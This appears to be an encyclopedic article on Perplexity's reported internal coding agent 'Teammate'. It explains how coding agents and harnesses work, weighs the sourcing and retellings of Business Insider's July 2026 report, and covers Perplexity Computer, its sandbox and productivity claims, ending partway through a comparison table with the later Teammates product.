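# Teammate, Perplexity's internal AI coding tool

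## Background: Perplexity and AI coding tools

Teammate is the codename of an internal AI coding tool at Perplexity, a San Francisco company best known for its AI search engine. Business Insider reported the tool's existence in July 2026, citing a person familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web's summary of that report (2026), Perplexity's engineers had been using Teammate since May, and the company might release it to the public later. AI coding tools write, change and test software using large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and code. Most of Perplexity's products run on other companies' models, and some of those companies sell coding tools that a public version of Teammate would compete with.

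### Perplexity

Aravind Srinivas, Denis Yarats, Johnny Ho and Andy Konwinski founded Perplexity in August 2022. Srinivas, the chief executive, had just left OpenAI. Yarats had been an AI researcher at Facebook and Ho an engineer at Quora, while Konwinski had co-founded the data company Databricks. Their first product was, oddly enough, a kind of coding tool. Contrary Research describes it as Bird SQL, which used an OpenAI system called Codex to turn everyday language into computer code. (OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for a coding agent, and that later product is the one meant from here on.)

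Perplexity released its search engine in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out. It searches the web, has a language model summarise the results, and adds footnotes that link to the pages. At the time, ChatGPT had no web access and could not cite anything. Kahn (2025) notes in *How Aravind Srinivas turned Perplexity AI into an $18 billion would-be Google* that the footnotes made invented answers rarer and easier to spot but did not eliminate them.

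Kahn also writes that the founders chose not to train their own language model because they had little money and training one could cost tens of millions of dollars. They also expected models to become interchangeable, so that companies would have to compete on the products they built on top. Perplexity therefore began with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, paying per query, and later added models from several other makers. It has some models of its own, but they are built on other companies' models. Sonar, for instance, is based on Meta's Llama. In an April 2026 post on X, which traeai reproduces, Perplexity said it had further trained a version of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese firm Alibaba, and was using it for a significant part of daily traffic. Cost is a large part of the reasoning. Srinivas told CNBC in June 2026 that he would probably use an open model that did the job 90% of the time if it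 were 10 to 20 times cheaper than the best closed one, according to NDTV Profit's *Perplexity CEO Keeps 2028 IPO Target Intact Ahead Of OpenAI, Anthropic Listings*.

The Information reported a $20 billion valuation for Perplexity in September 2025, and in August 2026 it reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest at more than $30 billion, according to Reuters' *Nvidia discusses Perplexity investment at valuation of more than US$30 billion* (2026). By November 2026 Srinivas had announced $1 billion in annualised revenue, which is the current pace of sales projected over a year. He credited much of the year's growth to Perplexity Computer, an agent system launched in February that divides a job among several AI models. But NDTV Profit's *We Don't Talk About Finances* (2026) notes that Perplexity pays Anthropic for every call to Claude, and that its model suppliers run competing apps and can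 raise their prices.

Well before Teammate, Perplexity's engineers heavily used other companies' coding tools. Shibu reported in *Perplexity CEO Says AI Coding Tools Cut Work Time* that the company had required them to use such tools, such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot.

### How coding tools developed

GitHub Copilot, which GitHub and OpenAI introduced in 2021, popularised code completion. As a programmer types, the editor sends the surrounding code to a model, and the model returns a likely continuation, which appears in grey after the cursor. The programmer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. A suggestion is usually a line or a short function. The model cannot run the code to check whether the suggestion works.

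Cursor, a complete code editor that the San Francisco startup Anysphere launched in 2023, moved more of the work to the model. Its Composer feature took an instruction in plain words and changed several files at once. The programmer then reviewed the added and removed lines and kept or rejected them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was using Composer with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for weekend projects when he coined the phrase "vibe coding" in early 2025. KSAT's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) recounts this without naming him. The phrase describes programming by telling a model what one wants and paying little attention to the code it returns.

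Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025 as a program for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Many of a programmer's usual tools already run there, including search, tests and version control (the system that records every change to the code), so an agent that can type commands can use them without a special connection. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* dates the larger shift to November 2025, when Anthropic released the Opus 4.5 model. In its account, Claude Code and the new model together changed the market from help inside an editor to agents that carry out whole tasks. Sacra writes for investors and focuses mostly on who gained sales, so its date is best read as marking a commercial change. The technical boundary between editor tools and terminal agents is also less clear than it was, since Cursor now has a terminal version and Claude Code works inside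 editors.

Background agents work on a remote computer while the programmer does something else. Cognition, another San Francisco startup, demonstrated one called Devin in March 2024, before Claude Code existed. An engineer assigns Devin a task in a message, as they might with a colleague, and Devin returns a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted for checks and approval before it joins the main code. Programmers were using pull requests to review each other's changes long before AI coding agents existed.

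To limit the damage an unsupervised agent can do, developers usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer (often a virtual one that exists only for the length of the task) where it can run code without touching live systems. If the agent deletes the wrong directory there, it damages only a copy. The protection depends on which systems the agent can reach from it, since an agent with a password for the customer database can still do harm from inside the sandbox.

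Automated checks run when the pull request arrives, and the change must pass them before it is accepted. Tests run pieces of the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Type checks look for mismatches, such as text where the program needs a number. Security scans look for known kinds of weakness, and AI reviewers are models that read the change and comment on it.

As AI coding tools have developed, programmers have come to read the code later in the process. With code completion, they see each suggestion before it enters the file. A background agent may finish a change of several hundred lines and get the tests passing before anyone reads it, which makes it more tempting to approve the change unread.

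### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Opening files and running programs is done by the software around it, which programmers call the harness. The harness gives the model tools, context, permissions and rules for when to stop. A coding agent combines a model with a harness to read files, edit code, run commands and act on the results in a loop.

Suppose an online shop has 25 products and shows ten per page, but the last five never appear. An engineer asks an agent to fix this. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the available tools, and the model responds with a command to run the tests. The harness confirms that its permissions allow the command, runs it, and adds the output to the conversation. One test failed because the page count was two instead of three.

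The model now starts from this error and goes through one full turn of the loop, from error to edit to new result. It outputs a request to search the files for the function that counts pages, then a request to open the file that contains it. The function divides the number of products by ten and drops the remainder, so 25 products give two pages. The model then outputs an edit that adds one to the result and a request to run the tests again. The first test now passes, but a different one fails because a shop with exactly 20 products gets three pages, the last of which is blank.

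On the next turn, the model reads the new failure and replaces its edit with a division that rounds up. This gives three pages for 25 products and two for 20, and all the tests pass. The model then writes a short summary without calling another tool, which signals the harness to stop. A background agent would open a pull request at this point.

Without the test for 20 products, the agent would have stopped after its first edit, which was wrong, and reported success. Passing tests are evidence only about the behaviour that someone thought to test.

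The model and the harness are worth judging separately, because the same model can do better or worse depending on which files the harness shows it and how the harness reports errors. Users can often swap the model and keep the harness. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* describes running GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, inside Anthropic's Claude Code, and reports that the setup was very easy, with some minor annoyances afterwards. A harness designed to work with models from several makers is called model-agnostic.

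Fixing the page count takes perhaps half a dozen tool requests. Long-horizon work is a job with many dependent steps that lasts hours or days, such as moving a large program from one database to another. In Z.ai's own tests, an earlier model, GLM-5.1, sometimes made thousands of tool requests over several hours on a single task. Two difficulties grow with length, one of which is memory. The model retains nothing between requests, so the harness must resend the conversation each time, and a long job eventually outgrows what the model can take in. The harness must then shorten or summarise the earlier part and may lose something that matters later.

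The other is the accumulation of mistakes. If a job has *n* steps, and each independently goes right with probability *p*, the chance that all go right is *pⁿ*. For 100 steps, this is about 37% when *p* = 0.99 and about 90% when *p* = 0.999. So a small gain in reliability per step can make much longer jobs feasible. The formula underestimates the chance of success for an agent with good tests, which can notice a wrong step and undo it, as the one in the shop did. If no test covers a mistake, later steps build on it.

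### Who makes and owns the rival tools

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each run by default on their maker's models, so the company that trains the model also designs the harness and sets the price of both. Codex has a terminal version and a background version that can return pull requests.

Cursor relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic while developing its own, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). When Anthropic released Claude Code, one of Cursor's main suppliers became a direct competitor. Sacra reports that Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority. The Decoder suggests that the same pressure made a sale to a wealthy owner more attractive.

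That owner is now SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which merged with his AI company xAI in February 2026. In April SpaceX announced that it had the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion to work with it. It chose the purchase in June, days after its stock market debut, and the deal took effect on 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The two companies had already released a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July. The deal gives Cursor access to SpaceX's large stock of AI chips and gives SpaceX a product that many professional programmers already use. Cursor keeps its name and still makes its own acquisitions, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* (2026); it announced one the day before the sale closed. Anysphere remains the legal entity.

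Until then, Cursor was probably the closest parallel to what a Perplexity coding tool would be, because it was built largely on models from companies that had begun to sell coding tools themselves. Perplexity appears to be in a similar position. In January 2026 it signed a three-year, $750 million agreement to use Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also gives it access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Now that the Cursor purchase is complete, each of those three companies has a leading coding tool of its own.

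## What Business Insider reported, and what the report rests on

The idea that Perplexity might enter this market comes from a single Business Insider article. PULSE's *Perplexity is building a secret weapon to join the AI coding wars* (2026), an aggregator page titled with the article's headline, lists it under 8 July. A Chinese technology site's summary, IT之家's *Perplexity自研AI编程工具曝光，公司程序员已投入使用* (2026), went up at 17:38 Beijing time that day, or 2:38 a.m. in San Francisco, so Business Insider had published by then, possibly on the evening of the 7th. The details below come from The Next Web's *Perplexity is quietly building an AI coding tool to rival Cursor* (2026) and other retellings, not from the original article.

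Business Insider's report drew on an internal announcement, screenshots, one unnamed person familiar with the matter, and chat messages by Denis Yarats, a Perplexity co-founder who is now its chief technology officer. These sources support different parts of the story.

| Claim | Support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity has an internal coding tool codenamed Teammate | The announcement, the screenshots and the unnamed person | Little |
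| Its engineers have used the tool since May | Screenshots, according to IT之家; The Next Web names no support | How many engineers, and how often |
| Its purpose is owning projects, investigating issues and monitoring services | The announcement | Whether it does these things well |
| Engineers ask it to find bugs in internal systems | Screenshots | Whether it finds them |
| Engineers should "stop looking at code" by the end of 2026 or sooner | Yarats's messages | Whether this was an order, a goal or a forecast |
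| Low-quality AI code will not be a problem if it passes quality checks | Yarats's messages | Which checks he meant |
| The tool is model-agnostic | The unnamed person | Which models it runs on |
| Perplexity may release it publicly | The unnamed person | Whether, when and at what price |

The May start date is often repeated, but its source is not entirely clear. The Next Web states it without attribution, right after a sentence credited to the unnamed person. IT之家 gives the date and the codename in a sentence that begins by mentioning the screenshots. The screenshots are a plausible source, since work chat messages usually carry dates, but the IT之家 writer may have combined facts from two different sources. Neither account gives a day. If the month is right, Perplexity's engineers had been using Teammate for between five and ten weeks when the article came out.

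### What the announcement and the messages describe

The Next Web quotes only about 25 words of the internal text, in one sentence from the announcement and two fragments from Yarats. The announcement's sentence reads, "It's built for long-horizon engineering work: owning projects, investigating issues, and monitoring services."

At a software company, owning a project means being responsible for it over time. After correcting the page count, an agent that owned the online shop's product pages would still have to keep track of other requests, choose what to do next and deal with whatever broke a month later. An investigation starts from a symptom, such as customers complaining that a page is slow, and may end without any change to the code. Monitoring has no natural end, and the agent has to notice a signal, such as a rise in failed payments, and start work without being asked.

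To do all this, the harness would need more than the loop that fixed the page count. It would need memory that outlasts a single job, a way to start a job without an engineer's message, and information from live systems, which a sandbox is normally isolated from. The announcement, as quoted, does not explain how Teammate handles any of these.

The Next Web and IT之家 add that Teammate is meant to run software projects from start to finish. Since they share the phrase, it probably comes from Business Insider's paraphrase of the announcement. The quoted sentence is less specific and would also fit a tool that investigates issues and monitors services while people still approve every change and decide when to release it.

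The screenshots are the only evidence of Teammate in use, and they support a more modest account of what it does. The only example the retellings give is looking for bugs in internal systems, which fits the second announced purpose but is a job an agent can do in an afternoon. The retellings mention no screenshot of Teammate working on a project for weeks or monitoring a live service, though Business Insider may have seen more than it described.

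Yarats wrote his messages a few weeks before Teammate went live inside the company, so around April. He may well have seen early versions, but he could not have been reporting what happened once engineers across the company began using it. His messages are good evidence of what he, as chief technology officer, wanted or expected that spring, but very weak evidence of how Teammate performs.

What he wanted is also somewhat uncertain. The Next Web quotes only the words "stop looking at code" from his first message, and paraphrases the "should" and the December deadline. He may have been giving an order, setting a target, or predicting that the tools would be good enough by then. None of the accounts reports that Perplexity changed its rules on who must approve a pull request, so the message was not necessarily an instruction to phase out human review. "Looking at code" covers more than review,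 since engineers read code to learn how a system works before they change it and to find out why it failed.

In his second message, Yarats responded to the complaint that AI writes "slop", meaning poor-quality code. He said slop was "not going to be a thing", provided that the code passed quality checks. The claim's meaning depends mostly on that condition, which Business Insider again paraphrases rather than quotes. If the checks include a human reader, then somebody is still looking at the code, which is in tension with his first message. If they are all automated, the claim is much bolder, because tests and scans would have to catch every kind of fault that a careful reader would have caught. Yarats's messages do not settle whether they can, which would have to be tested.

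### What this evidence can establish

It seems safe to accept that Teammate existed, had that name and was in use by July 2026. The announcement, the screenshots and the unnamed person all support this, and Perplexity had a chance to dispute the story before it ran. The announcement was also addressed to the tool's intended users, who would have noticed at once if it did not exist. The retellings do not describe how Business Insider authenticated the documents, but Perplexity could easily have said so if they were forged.

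The Next Web ends its article by cautioning that Business Insider's report "rests on a single source". This is right about the possible launch and about the tool being model-agnostic, but it overlooks the documents the article has just described. The caution could still be true if one person supplied everything, in which case that person also chose what Business Insider saw. An enthusiast would tend to pass on screenshots of Teammate doing well, and a critic might pick out the bluntest thing the chief technology officer had written. Even genuine documents could therefore give a one-sided picture.

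For the same reason, the documents cannot show how good the tool is. In a launch announcement, a tool's makers describe what they hope for and try to persuade colleagues to use it. A screenshot of an engineer assigning Teammate a bug is evidence that the engineer thought it worth trying. A fuller assessment would require knowing how many such jobs Teammate received, how many it completed, and how many of its fixes were still in place some weeks later. A few screenshots also cannot establish what share of Perplexity's code the tool writes, or whether it costs less than the Cursor or Copilot subscriptions the company's engineers already had.

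The unnamed person's claim that Teammate is model-agnostic deserves more trust than their other claim. It describes the tool as it is now, and anyone who used Teammate could probably see whether it runs on several makers' models, perhaps from a menu. The claim also fits how Perplexity builds most of its products. But it is vague, since "model-agnostic" could mean that engineers choose a model for each job, that the harness chooses for them, or only that Perplexity could swap the model without rewriting much.

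A possible launch is harder to know about because it depends on a decision that Perplexity's executives may not have made by July. The phrase "familiar with the matter" does not show whether the person took part in such discussions or heard about them secondhand. The claim that the tool "may" launch "later" is also almost impossible to refute, since it could be true even if the tool never launches. Yet the story of a contest with Cursor and Claude Code depends entirely on this claim. Without it, Business Insider's material describes the less remarkable case of a technology company making a tool for its own engineers.

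Perplexity's spokesperson declined to comment. Companies commonly refuse to discuss both unreleased products and internal software they never intend to sell. A refusal is about equally likely in either case, so it is little evidence for or against a launch. Perplexity later began selling general work agents called Teammates. *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work, Taking On OpenAI's Dots*, in The Free Press Journal, lists an on-call engineer among their sample jobs, but the shared name does not establish that one product grew out of the other.

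### What the accounts leave out

The Next Web and IT之家 give the fullest accounts of Teammate, but neither describes its architecture, so it is unclear what "built" means. Perplexity may have written a complete harness, or it may have added its own instructions, permissions and chat connections to an existing one, much as Interconnects ran a Chinese open model inside Claude Code. Either would count as an internal coding tool, but the second would take far less work and be harder to sell as a rival to the product it was based on.

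The accounts do not name the models either. Teammate is model-agnostic, but the choice of model still matters commercially. If Perplexity's engineers mostly chose Claude, Perplexity was paying the maker of Claude Code for most jobs. If they mostly used a cheap open model, the economics of a public version would be quite different, and its quality might be too.

The number of users is also missing. "Engineers" could mean a pilot group of five or the whole department. No results are given, such as a success rate, a count of accepted pull requests, or a comparison with the tools engineers had before. There is also no cost figure, and the cost of such a tool depends heavily on its design. An agent that called a model once a minute to check a service would make 1,440 calls a day, while one that ran only when ordinary alert software triggered it might make a handful on a quiet day. The announcement's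 phrase "monitoring services" could describe either design.

Finally, the accounts do not mention what Teammate may do without permission. An agent that only reads error logs and suggests fixes can waste an engineer's time, while one that can also release those fixes to live systems can take a service down. Without knowing which Teammate resembles, readers cannot tell how far Perplexity had gone towards what Yarats had in mind.

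### How retellings changed the story

Other outlets mostly made small changes when they took up the article, and these tended to make the tool sound more proven or the plan more definite. vc.ru's Russian summary, *Perplexity разрабатывает ИИ-инструмент для программирования*, is an exception. It opens by saying that the company is testing Teammate internally, which suggests a trial, but later reports that staff have used it since May. It is otherwise careful, attributing the purpose to the announcement and the bug-hunting to the screenshots, and it includes the refusal to comment, which IT之家 leaves out.

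*Startup with Belarusian roots developed an AI tool for programming*, from the Belarusian site Nasha Niva, is based on another outlet's retelling of the story. It names Business Insider as the origin but omits the attributions to the announcement, the screenshots and the unnamed person, as well as the refusal to comment. It also says the company has used Teammate to detect errors, which is closer to claiming an achievement than The Next Web's statement that engineers give it the job of hunting bugs. Oddly, the article presents Yarats, who was born in Belarus, as the local interest but omits his messages, the story's only evidence from a named person.

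Charter 97's *Основанный белорусом стартап создал ИИ-инструмент для программирования* (2026), published on 9 July, goes further and lists detecting failures in internal systems among the tasks the tool helps with. That item came from the screenshots, while the rest of the list came from the announcement. Because the list doesn't separate them, a reader cannot tell that Business Insider had seen an example of failure detection but only a statement of intent for the other items.

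Translation also changed the wording. IT之家 rendered "owning projects" in Chinese as taking full charge of them, which is rather stronger. vc.ru used a Russian phrase that means something like supporting them, which is weaker because an engineer who supports a project helps whoever is responsible for it.

Yarats's remarks changed more. The Next Web reports him as saying that engineers should stop looking at code, while IT之家 reports that they will no longer need to go through it by hand, which turns a demand on staff into a prediction about technology. IT之家 also puts the whole slop remark in quotation marks and has Yarats write that the problem does not exist so long as the code passes its checks. The Next Web quotes only the first half and keeps it in the future tense. A reader of the Chinese version would reasonably conclude that Perplexity already considered the quality problem solved.

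Headlines did the most to make a launch seem certain. In headlines that PULSE collected, Analytics India Magazine said Perplexity was building a competitor to Claude Code and Cursor, and Analytics Insight said it was already taking on Claude Code. The Next Web's headline described a tool built to rival those products, but its article acknowledged that it is unclear whether Teammate will ever ship.

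PULSE counted six articles and described their publishers as six independent news sources. The newsrooms may be independent, but The Next Web, IT之家, vc.ru, Nasha Niva and Charter 97 all credit Business Insider and add no documents or witnesses of their own, so their articles don't confirm its report.

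## What Perplexity has said and released itself

Perplexity would not discuss Teammate, but its executives had been talking publicly about AI coding for a year when Business Insider published its article. The company also began selling its own agents in February 2026, and by November they did much of what the leaked announcement had described. These statements and products help in judging how much of Teammate was new and whether Perplexity has since started selling it under a slightly different name.

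### The 2025 mandate

In remarks to the startup accelerator Y Combinator that Shibu reported in July 2025, Srinivas discussed Perplexity's rule that engineers must use a coding tool such as Cursor. He said the tools had cut the time engineers spent experimenting on a new task from three or four days to one hour, and called the speed at which the company could now fix bugs and release changes "crazy".

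With eight-hour working days, that is a speed-up of 24 to 32 times, but only for experimenting, which usually means making a rough version to see whether an idea works. Srinivas gave no figures for the testing, review and repair needed to turn the rough version into something customers can rely on. On a 14-day project with three and a half days of experimenting, the saving would be about a quarter of the total time.

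He also said that the tools introduced new bugs that engineers were unfamiliar with and did not know how to fix. This is probably the more reliable part of his account, since an executive praising his own policy has little reason to invent a drawback. When a function written by a model breaks, the engineer who accepted it has to work out why it works as it does, which they would roughly remember if they had written it themselves the week before. By spring 2026 Yarats was telling the company's engineers to stop looking at code, which would make them even less familiar with it. That is workable only if an agent can also find and fix the bugs.

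Yarats may have had money in the tools his engineers were using. An undated speaker biography, Data Council's *Denis Yarats*, describes him as an angel investor (someone who puts their own money into young companies) in both Cursor and Cognition, the maker of Devin. It says he was then developing Perplexity's web browser, Comet, so it probably dates from around 2025. Speakers often supply such text themselves, so it is decent evidence that he invested, but it gives no amounts and does not establish what he still held in 2026. A stake in Cursor would give him a reason to speak well of AI coding in general, but hardly a reason to build a competitor.

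### How Perplexity built Computer

Perplexity Computer was a late addition to the company's plans. Dmitry Shevelenko, the chief business officer, said it grew out of advances in AI models in December 2025 and that Perplexity built it in two months (Jones, *Perplexity’s ‘Computer’ wasn’t always planned*, 2026). For the first month, the engineers worked in Claude Code. After that, employees used the unfinished Computer to modify its own code, animate its logo and plan how to sell it.

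Perplexity was therefore developing software partly with its own agent by around late January 2026, about three months before its engineers began using Teammate. Shevelenko also told Jones that in six months, one of his top three priorities would be something he did not yet know about. If plans change that quickly, the fact that Perplexity's public plans don't include a coding tool is weak evidence that it won't sell one, and Perplexity could just as easily drop a plan that Business Insider's source had heard about in July.

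Computer went on sale on 25 February to subscribers of the $200-a-month Max plan. The user describes the result they want, and a central model called the orchestrator breaks the goal into subtasks. It gives each subtask to a sub-agent, which has its own instructions and may run on a different model. Sub-agents can work at the same time, and Computer then combines their results (Singh, *All about 'Perplexity Computer', the new multi-model digital worker system*, 2026).

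At launch, Computer could use 19 models. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 handled orchestration and coding, Google's Gemini did in-depth research, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 handled broad web searches and long documents, and xAI's Grok did light tasks where speed mattered. Two other Google models made images and video. Users could also assign subtasks to particular models.

If the online shop wants a page that compares its prices with its competitors', the orchestrator might have Gemini collect the prices, Claude write the page and an image model draw a banner. Much of this can happen at once, although Claude needs to know what format the prices will be in. The work of fixing the page-count bug can hardly be divided, because each step depends on the result of the one before. In February Claude, which was already the orchestrator, would have done all of that work. So for ordinary coding, Computer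 was close to a single-model tool, and the model came from the maker of Claude Code.

Srinivas described the product differently to Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*: "The orchestration is the product. The model is a tool." That description fits the price-comparison page much better than it fits debugging. When Perplexity launched a version of Computer for businesses in March, it used the names of two prospective competitors to sell its own agent, advertising that it could "handle coding with Codex and Claude" (CIO Dive).

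### Fixing bugs from Slack

In the same interview, Srinivas told Goldman that Perplexity's staff were already using Computer to debug code, often from their phones or Slack. So staff had been finding bugs, the one reported use of Teammate, with another Perplexity agent five months earlier. If Teammate added anything, it was presumably in the longer jobs the announcement listed.

Slack later published an undated customer story describing how this works. Perplexity's team connected its agent harness to Slack with a few hundred lines of code and had a prototype within days. When Jenny Sung, who works in product marketing, finds a bug, she reports it in a channel, tags an engineer and asks Computer to fix it. Computer opens a pull request on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and posts it in the same conversation. The engineer can review and approve it without leaving Slack. Nate Kupp,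 a vice president of engineering, said that colleagues often tag Computer in passing and that it completes the task in one attempt.

Slack published the story to promote its own app, so it chose examples that went well. The story doesn't say how many pull requests engineers rejected, or how many fixes broke something else. But its description of the procedure is useful. Someone who may not be able to read the code can start a change to it, and an engineer comes in only at the end. The engineer still has to approve the change, but one who does so from a chat thread may look at little more than the agent's summary. The story is undated, so it could describe the company before or after Yarats sent his messages.

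### Adding the parts of an engineering agent

In 2026, Perplexity gave Computer lasting memory, tasks that start on their own and connections to live systems, according to Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's own notices. Teammate would have needed all three for the jobs described in its announcement.

In the update of 4 May, Computer began to draft a plan before a long or expensive task and wait for the user to approve it. It also began to show each file edit as a list of added and removed lines, which Perplexity said would make edits easier to review and trust. Perplexity therefore made code changes easier for customers to inspect in the same month that its own engineers started using Teammate, and only weeks after Yarats had told them that they should stop looking at code. Perplexity may have expected more of its engineers' tools than of its customers',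 but it designed its public products on the assumption that somebody would check the work.

Perplexity added memory in July with a feature called Brain. It keeps a record of the user's sessions, files and past decisions and updates it overnight, so that new tasks can draw on what worked and what failed before. Perplexity reported that on tasks with earlier context, Brain made answers correct 25% more often and cut costs by 13%, but it did not say what the tasks were. A coding agent that was responsible for a project would need to remember things like why a team rejected a database design three months ago, which is rather harder than remembering that a customer likes a certain report format.

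Two days later Perplexity announced SPACE, the sandbox where Computer now runs its tasks. Dotson writes in *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026) that the company first tried existing sandboxes and found that many left passwords and keys exposed, while others suited short jobs but caused confusion in sessions lasting hours or days. SPACE runs each task in a small virtual machine based on Firecracker, open-source software from Amazon's cloud division. It can pause a session, resume it later or branch it into several sandboxes. A coding agent could use branching to try two repairs from the same starting point and keep the one that passed more tests.

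In late July Perplexity also let users give Computer the key to an outside service without exposing the key inside the sandbox. This prevents an agent from leaking the key, but not from misusing the access it provides. For example, an agent with permission to delete customer records can still delete the wrong ones. In August Perplexity let users make Computer stop and ask before using a particular tool, which addresses that risk more directly.

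Perplexity must have begun work on SPACE before Business Insider's article, because SPACE appeared a week later and a company could hardly design and test a new sandbox in that time. Dotson's account also shows that Computer could by then run on a schedule or start work when data changed. In October Perplexity released a fuller version of this feature, Automations, which can build on earlier runs and pause for review before actions with serious consequences.

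On 21 September, Perplexity released Computer for Builders, which gave Computer access to live systems for Pro and Max subscribers who make software. It included connections to GitHub for code, Vercel for putting websites and apps online, and Datadog for monitoring them, among other services. One of Perplexity's sample requests is for Computer to implement a feature, open a pull request, deploy the feature with Vercel and monitor the release in Datadog. For a single feature, that is most of what running a software project from start to finish would involve. The request doesn't include a step for someone to approve the pull request before the feature goes live, although users could require approval for individual actions.

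By October, Perplexity was selling the main components that the leaked announcement implied. It is unknown whether Teammate had them in May, but Perplexity had tried Computer on its own staff before selling it, so it may well have done the same with these components. The release notes consist mostly of sample requests, however. A request such as "monitor the release in Datadog" is evidence that the agent can connect to Datadog, but not that it can tell a serious fault from a harmless spike in traffic.

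### Search as Code and agent skills

Perplexity's technical report on "Search as Code" is about research, but several of its methods would carry over to a coding agent. AI agents usually search the web much as people do, by writing a query, reading the results and writing another query. With Search as Code, the model instead writes a short Python program to search, as The Decoder's *Perplexity's "Search as Code" lets AI models write their own search pipelines* explains.

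The program runs in a sandbox and calls small functions that each do one part of a search engine's work, such as fetching results, removing duplicates or ranking them. It can run many searches at once and discard irrelevant results before the model sees them, which saves room in the conversation that the harness has to resend with every request. Similarly, a million lines of error logs are too many for a coding agent to read usefully, so an agent investigating a crash can write a program that finds the twelve lines recorded just before it.

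Perplexity tested the method on 200 serious software vulnerabilities published between 2023 and 2025. For each one, the agent had to find the vendor's official notice, the affected product and the exact version that fixed the fault. Its program first searched in ways suited to how each vendor lays out its notices, then looked for gaps in the results and searched again. Finally, it checked that the vulnerability, product and version matched. Perplexity reported that the agent succeeded with 85% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process and providers charge for) than its standard system. Competing systems got less than a quarter of the data right.

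The task is close to real maintenance work, since an engineer replacing a vulnerable component needs to know which version is safe. But Perplexity chose the task and ran the comparison with its competitors itself. The comparison with its own standard system is more informative, because the company had less reason to handicap its own product. In that comparison, the improvement ranged from 7% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, to 45% on WANDR, Perplexity's own test of broad research.

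In August the company added that two rounds of changes had raised the method's "execution reliability" from 81.9% to 92.6%. It did not define the term, which probably means the share of programs that run without failing. If a job needs five such programs in a row and each succeeds independently, the chance that all five succeed rises from about 37% to about 68%. A program that ran without failing but filtered out the right answer would presumably still count as a success.

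These results are good evidence that Perplexity can run large amounts of model-written code and make that process more dependable. They are much weaker evidence on whether its agents write code worth keeping. A search program is short and the agent can discard it after one use, whereas changes to a company's main code stay for years and other people or agents have to build on them.

Skills are a simpler component. Each contains instructions for one kind of job, which an agent loads only when it needs them. An engineering team might write one for updating the shop's payment system, including which tests to run, whom to warn and how to undo the change. Without it, the agent would have to guess, or the harness would have to include the instructions in every request. Perplexity let teams share skills in May, offered them to outside developers in July and opened a public marketplace for them in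 September. The eight it added to Computer in November include one that maps the files and functions in a codebase and how they depend on each other, and one that checks websites for two critical vulnerabilities.

Skills are mostly written instructions, so a company can keep them when it changes models, which suits a model-agnostic tool. They are less useful for keeping customers, because Perplexity's November update also let users install skills packaged in an open standard that works with other companies' agents. A team that moved to another tool could take many of its instructions with it.

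### What the productivity figures measure

Perplexity has published two widely different estimates of how much work Computer does. In March 2026 the company said Computer had completed 3.25 years of work in four weeks and saved about $1.6 million in labour costs, based on more than 16,000 queries in internal testing, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Computer for Enterprise Completed 3.25 Years of Work in Four Weeks*. Slack's customer story cites an internal Perplexity estimate of about $105 million for Computer's first month, across engineering, marketing, communications and sales.

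The second figure is more than 60 times the first. They do not necessarily contradict each other, since they may cover different periods and tasks, and Perplexity may have valued the work differently. But the $105 million is hard to interpret. It is Perplexity's estimate of the value an agent produced inside the company in its first month, and it exceeds the company's monthly revenue many months later, which was about $83 million based on the $1 billion in annualised revenue that Srinivas announced in November.

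The March figure is odd in a different way. If a year of work means 2,000 working hours, the labour saved would have cost about $246 an hour, which is high even for San Francisco. If it means a calendar year of 8,760 hours, the cost falls to a more typical $56 an hour, but "3.25 years of work" would then equal about 14 years of full-time work for one person.

Estimates like these usually start from how long a person would have taken to do each task. Perplexity's March test based these times on benchmarks from institutions such as McKinsey and Harvard. This method counts the full time for a task even if nobody would have done it by hand. For example, a marketer who asks for five versions of a chart because each takes a minute has not saved the company the labour of making five charts. The method also overstates the saving if a colleague has to correct the result. For code, that correction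 might come weeks later, when a customer finds the bug.

*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of such problems in its study of one researcher's use of an AI agent over 115 days. The researcher designed and used the system, supplied and analysed the data, and benefited from the result. The study had no control group or earlier period for comparison, and the researcher listed the outputs afterwards without systematically counting abandoned work. The paper concludes that claims about the agent's effect on productivity would be inappropriate. Perplexity's published figures have much the same weaknesses, and the company was also selling the product it was assessing.

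Perplexity's statements are more useful as descriptions of practice than as evidence of time saved. The company says that it made coding tools compulsory, that it started building Computer in Claude Code, and that its marketers can start bug fixes from Slack. These claims are believable because many employees would know if they were untrue. An engineer can also see directly that a rough version took an hour. But to find out how long the same month's work would have taken without the tools, the company would have to compare similar tasks done with and without them, and count later repairs.

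### Whether Teammates is the reported tool

In early November 2026 Perplexity released Teammates as a research preview, a label companies use for products they are still testing. Teammates is a set of agents that each take on a continuing role, such as monitoring bug reports, tracking a company's sales figures or researching a market. *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users* (Sugue, 2026) describes how an agent plans the work, carries it out and returns the result for review. If the goal is broad, the agent works out which parts can proceed in parallel and starts additional agents, each with its own isolated computer. It can keep monitoring the project after the first job is done.

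The similar name naturally raises the possibility that this is the tool from Business Insider's article. The known details compare as follows.

| | Teammate, as reported in July | Teammates, as released in November |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Long-horizon engineering: owning projects, investigating issues, monitoring services | Ongoing work of many kinds, including engineering |
| Tasks | Finding bugs in internal systems | Sorting email, tracking competitors, running advertisements, legal research, investigating software faults |
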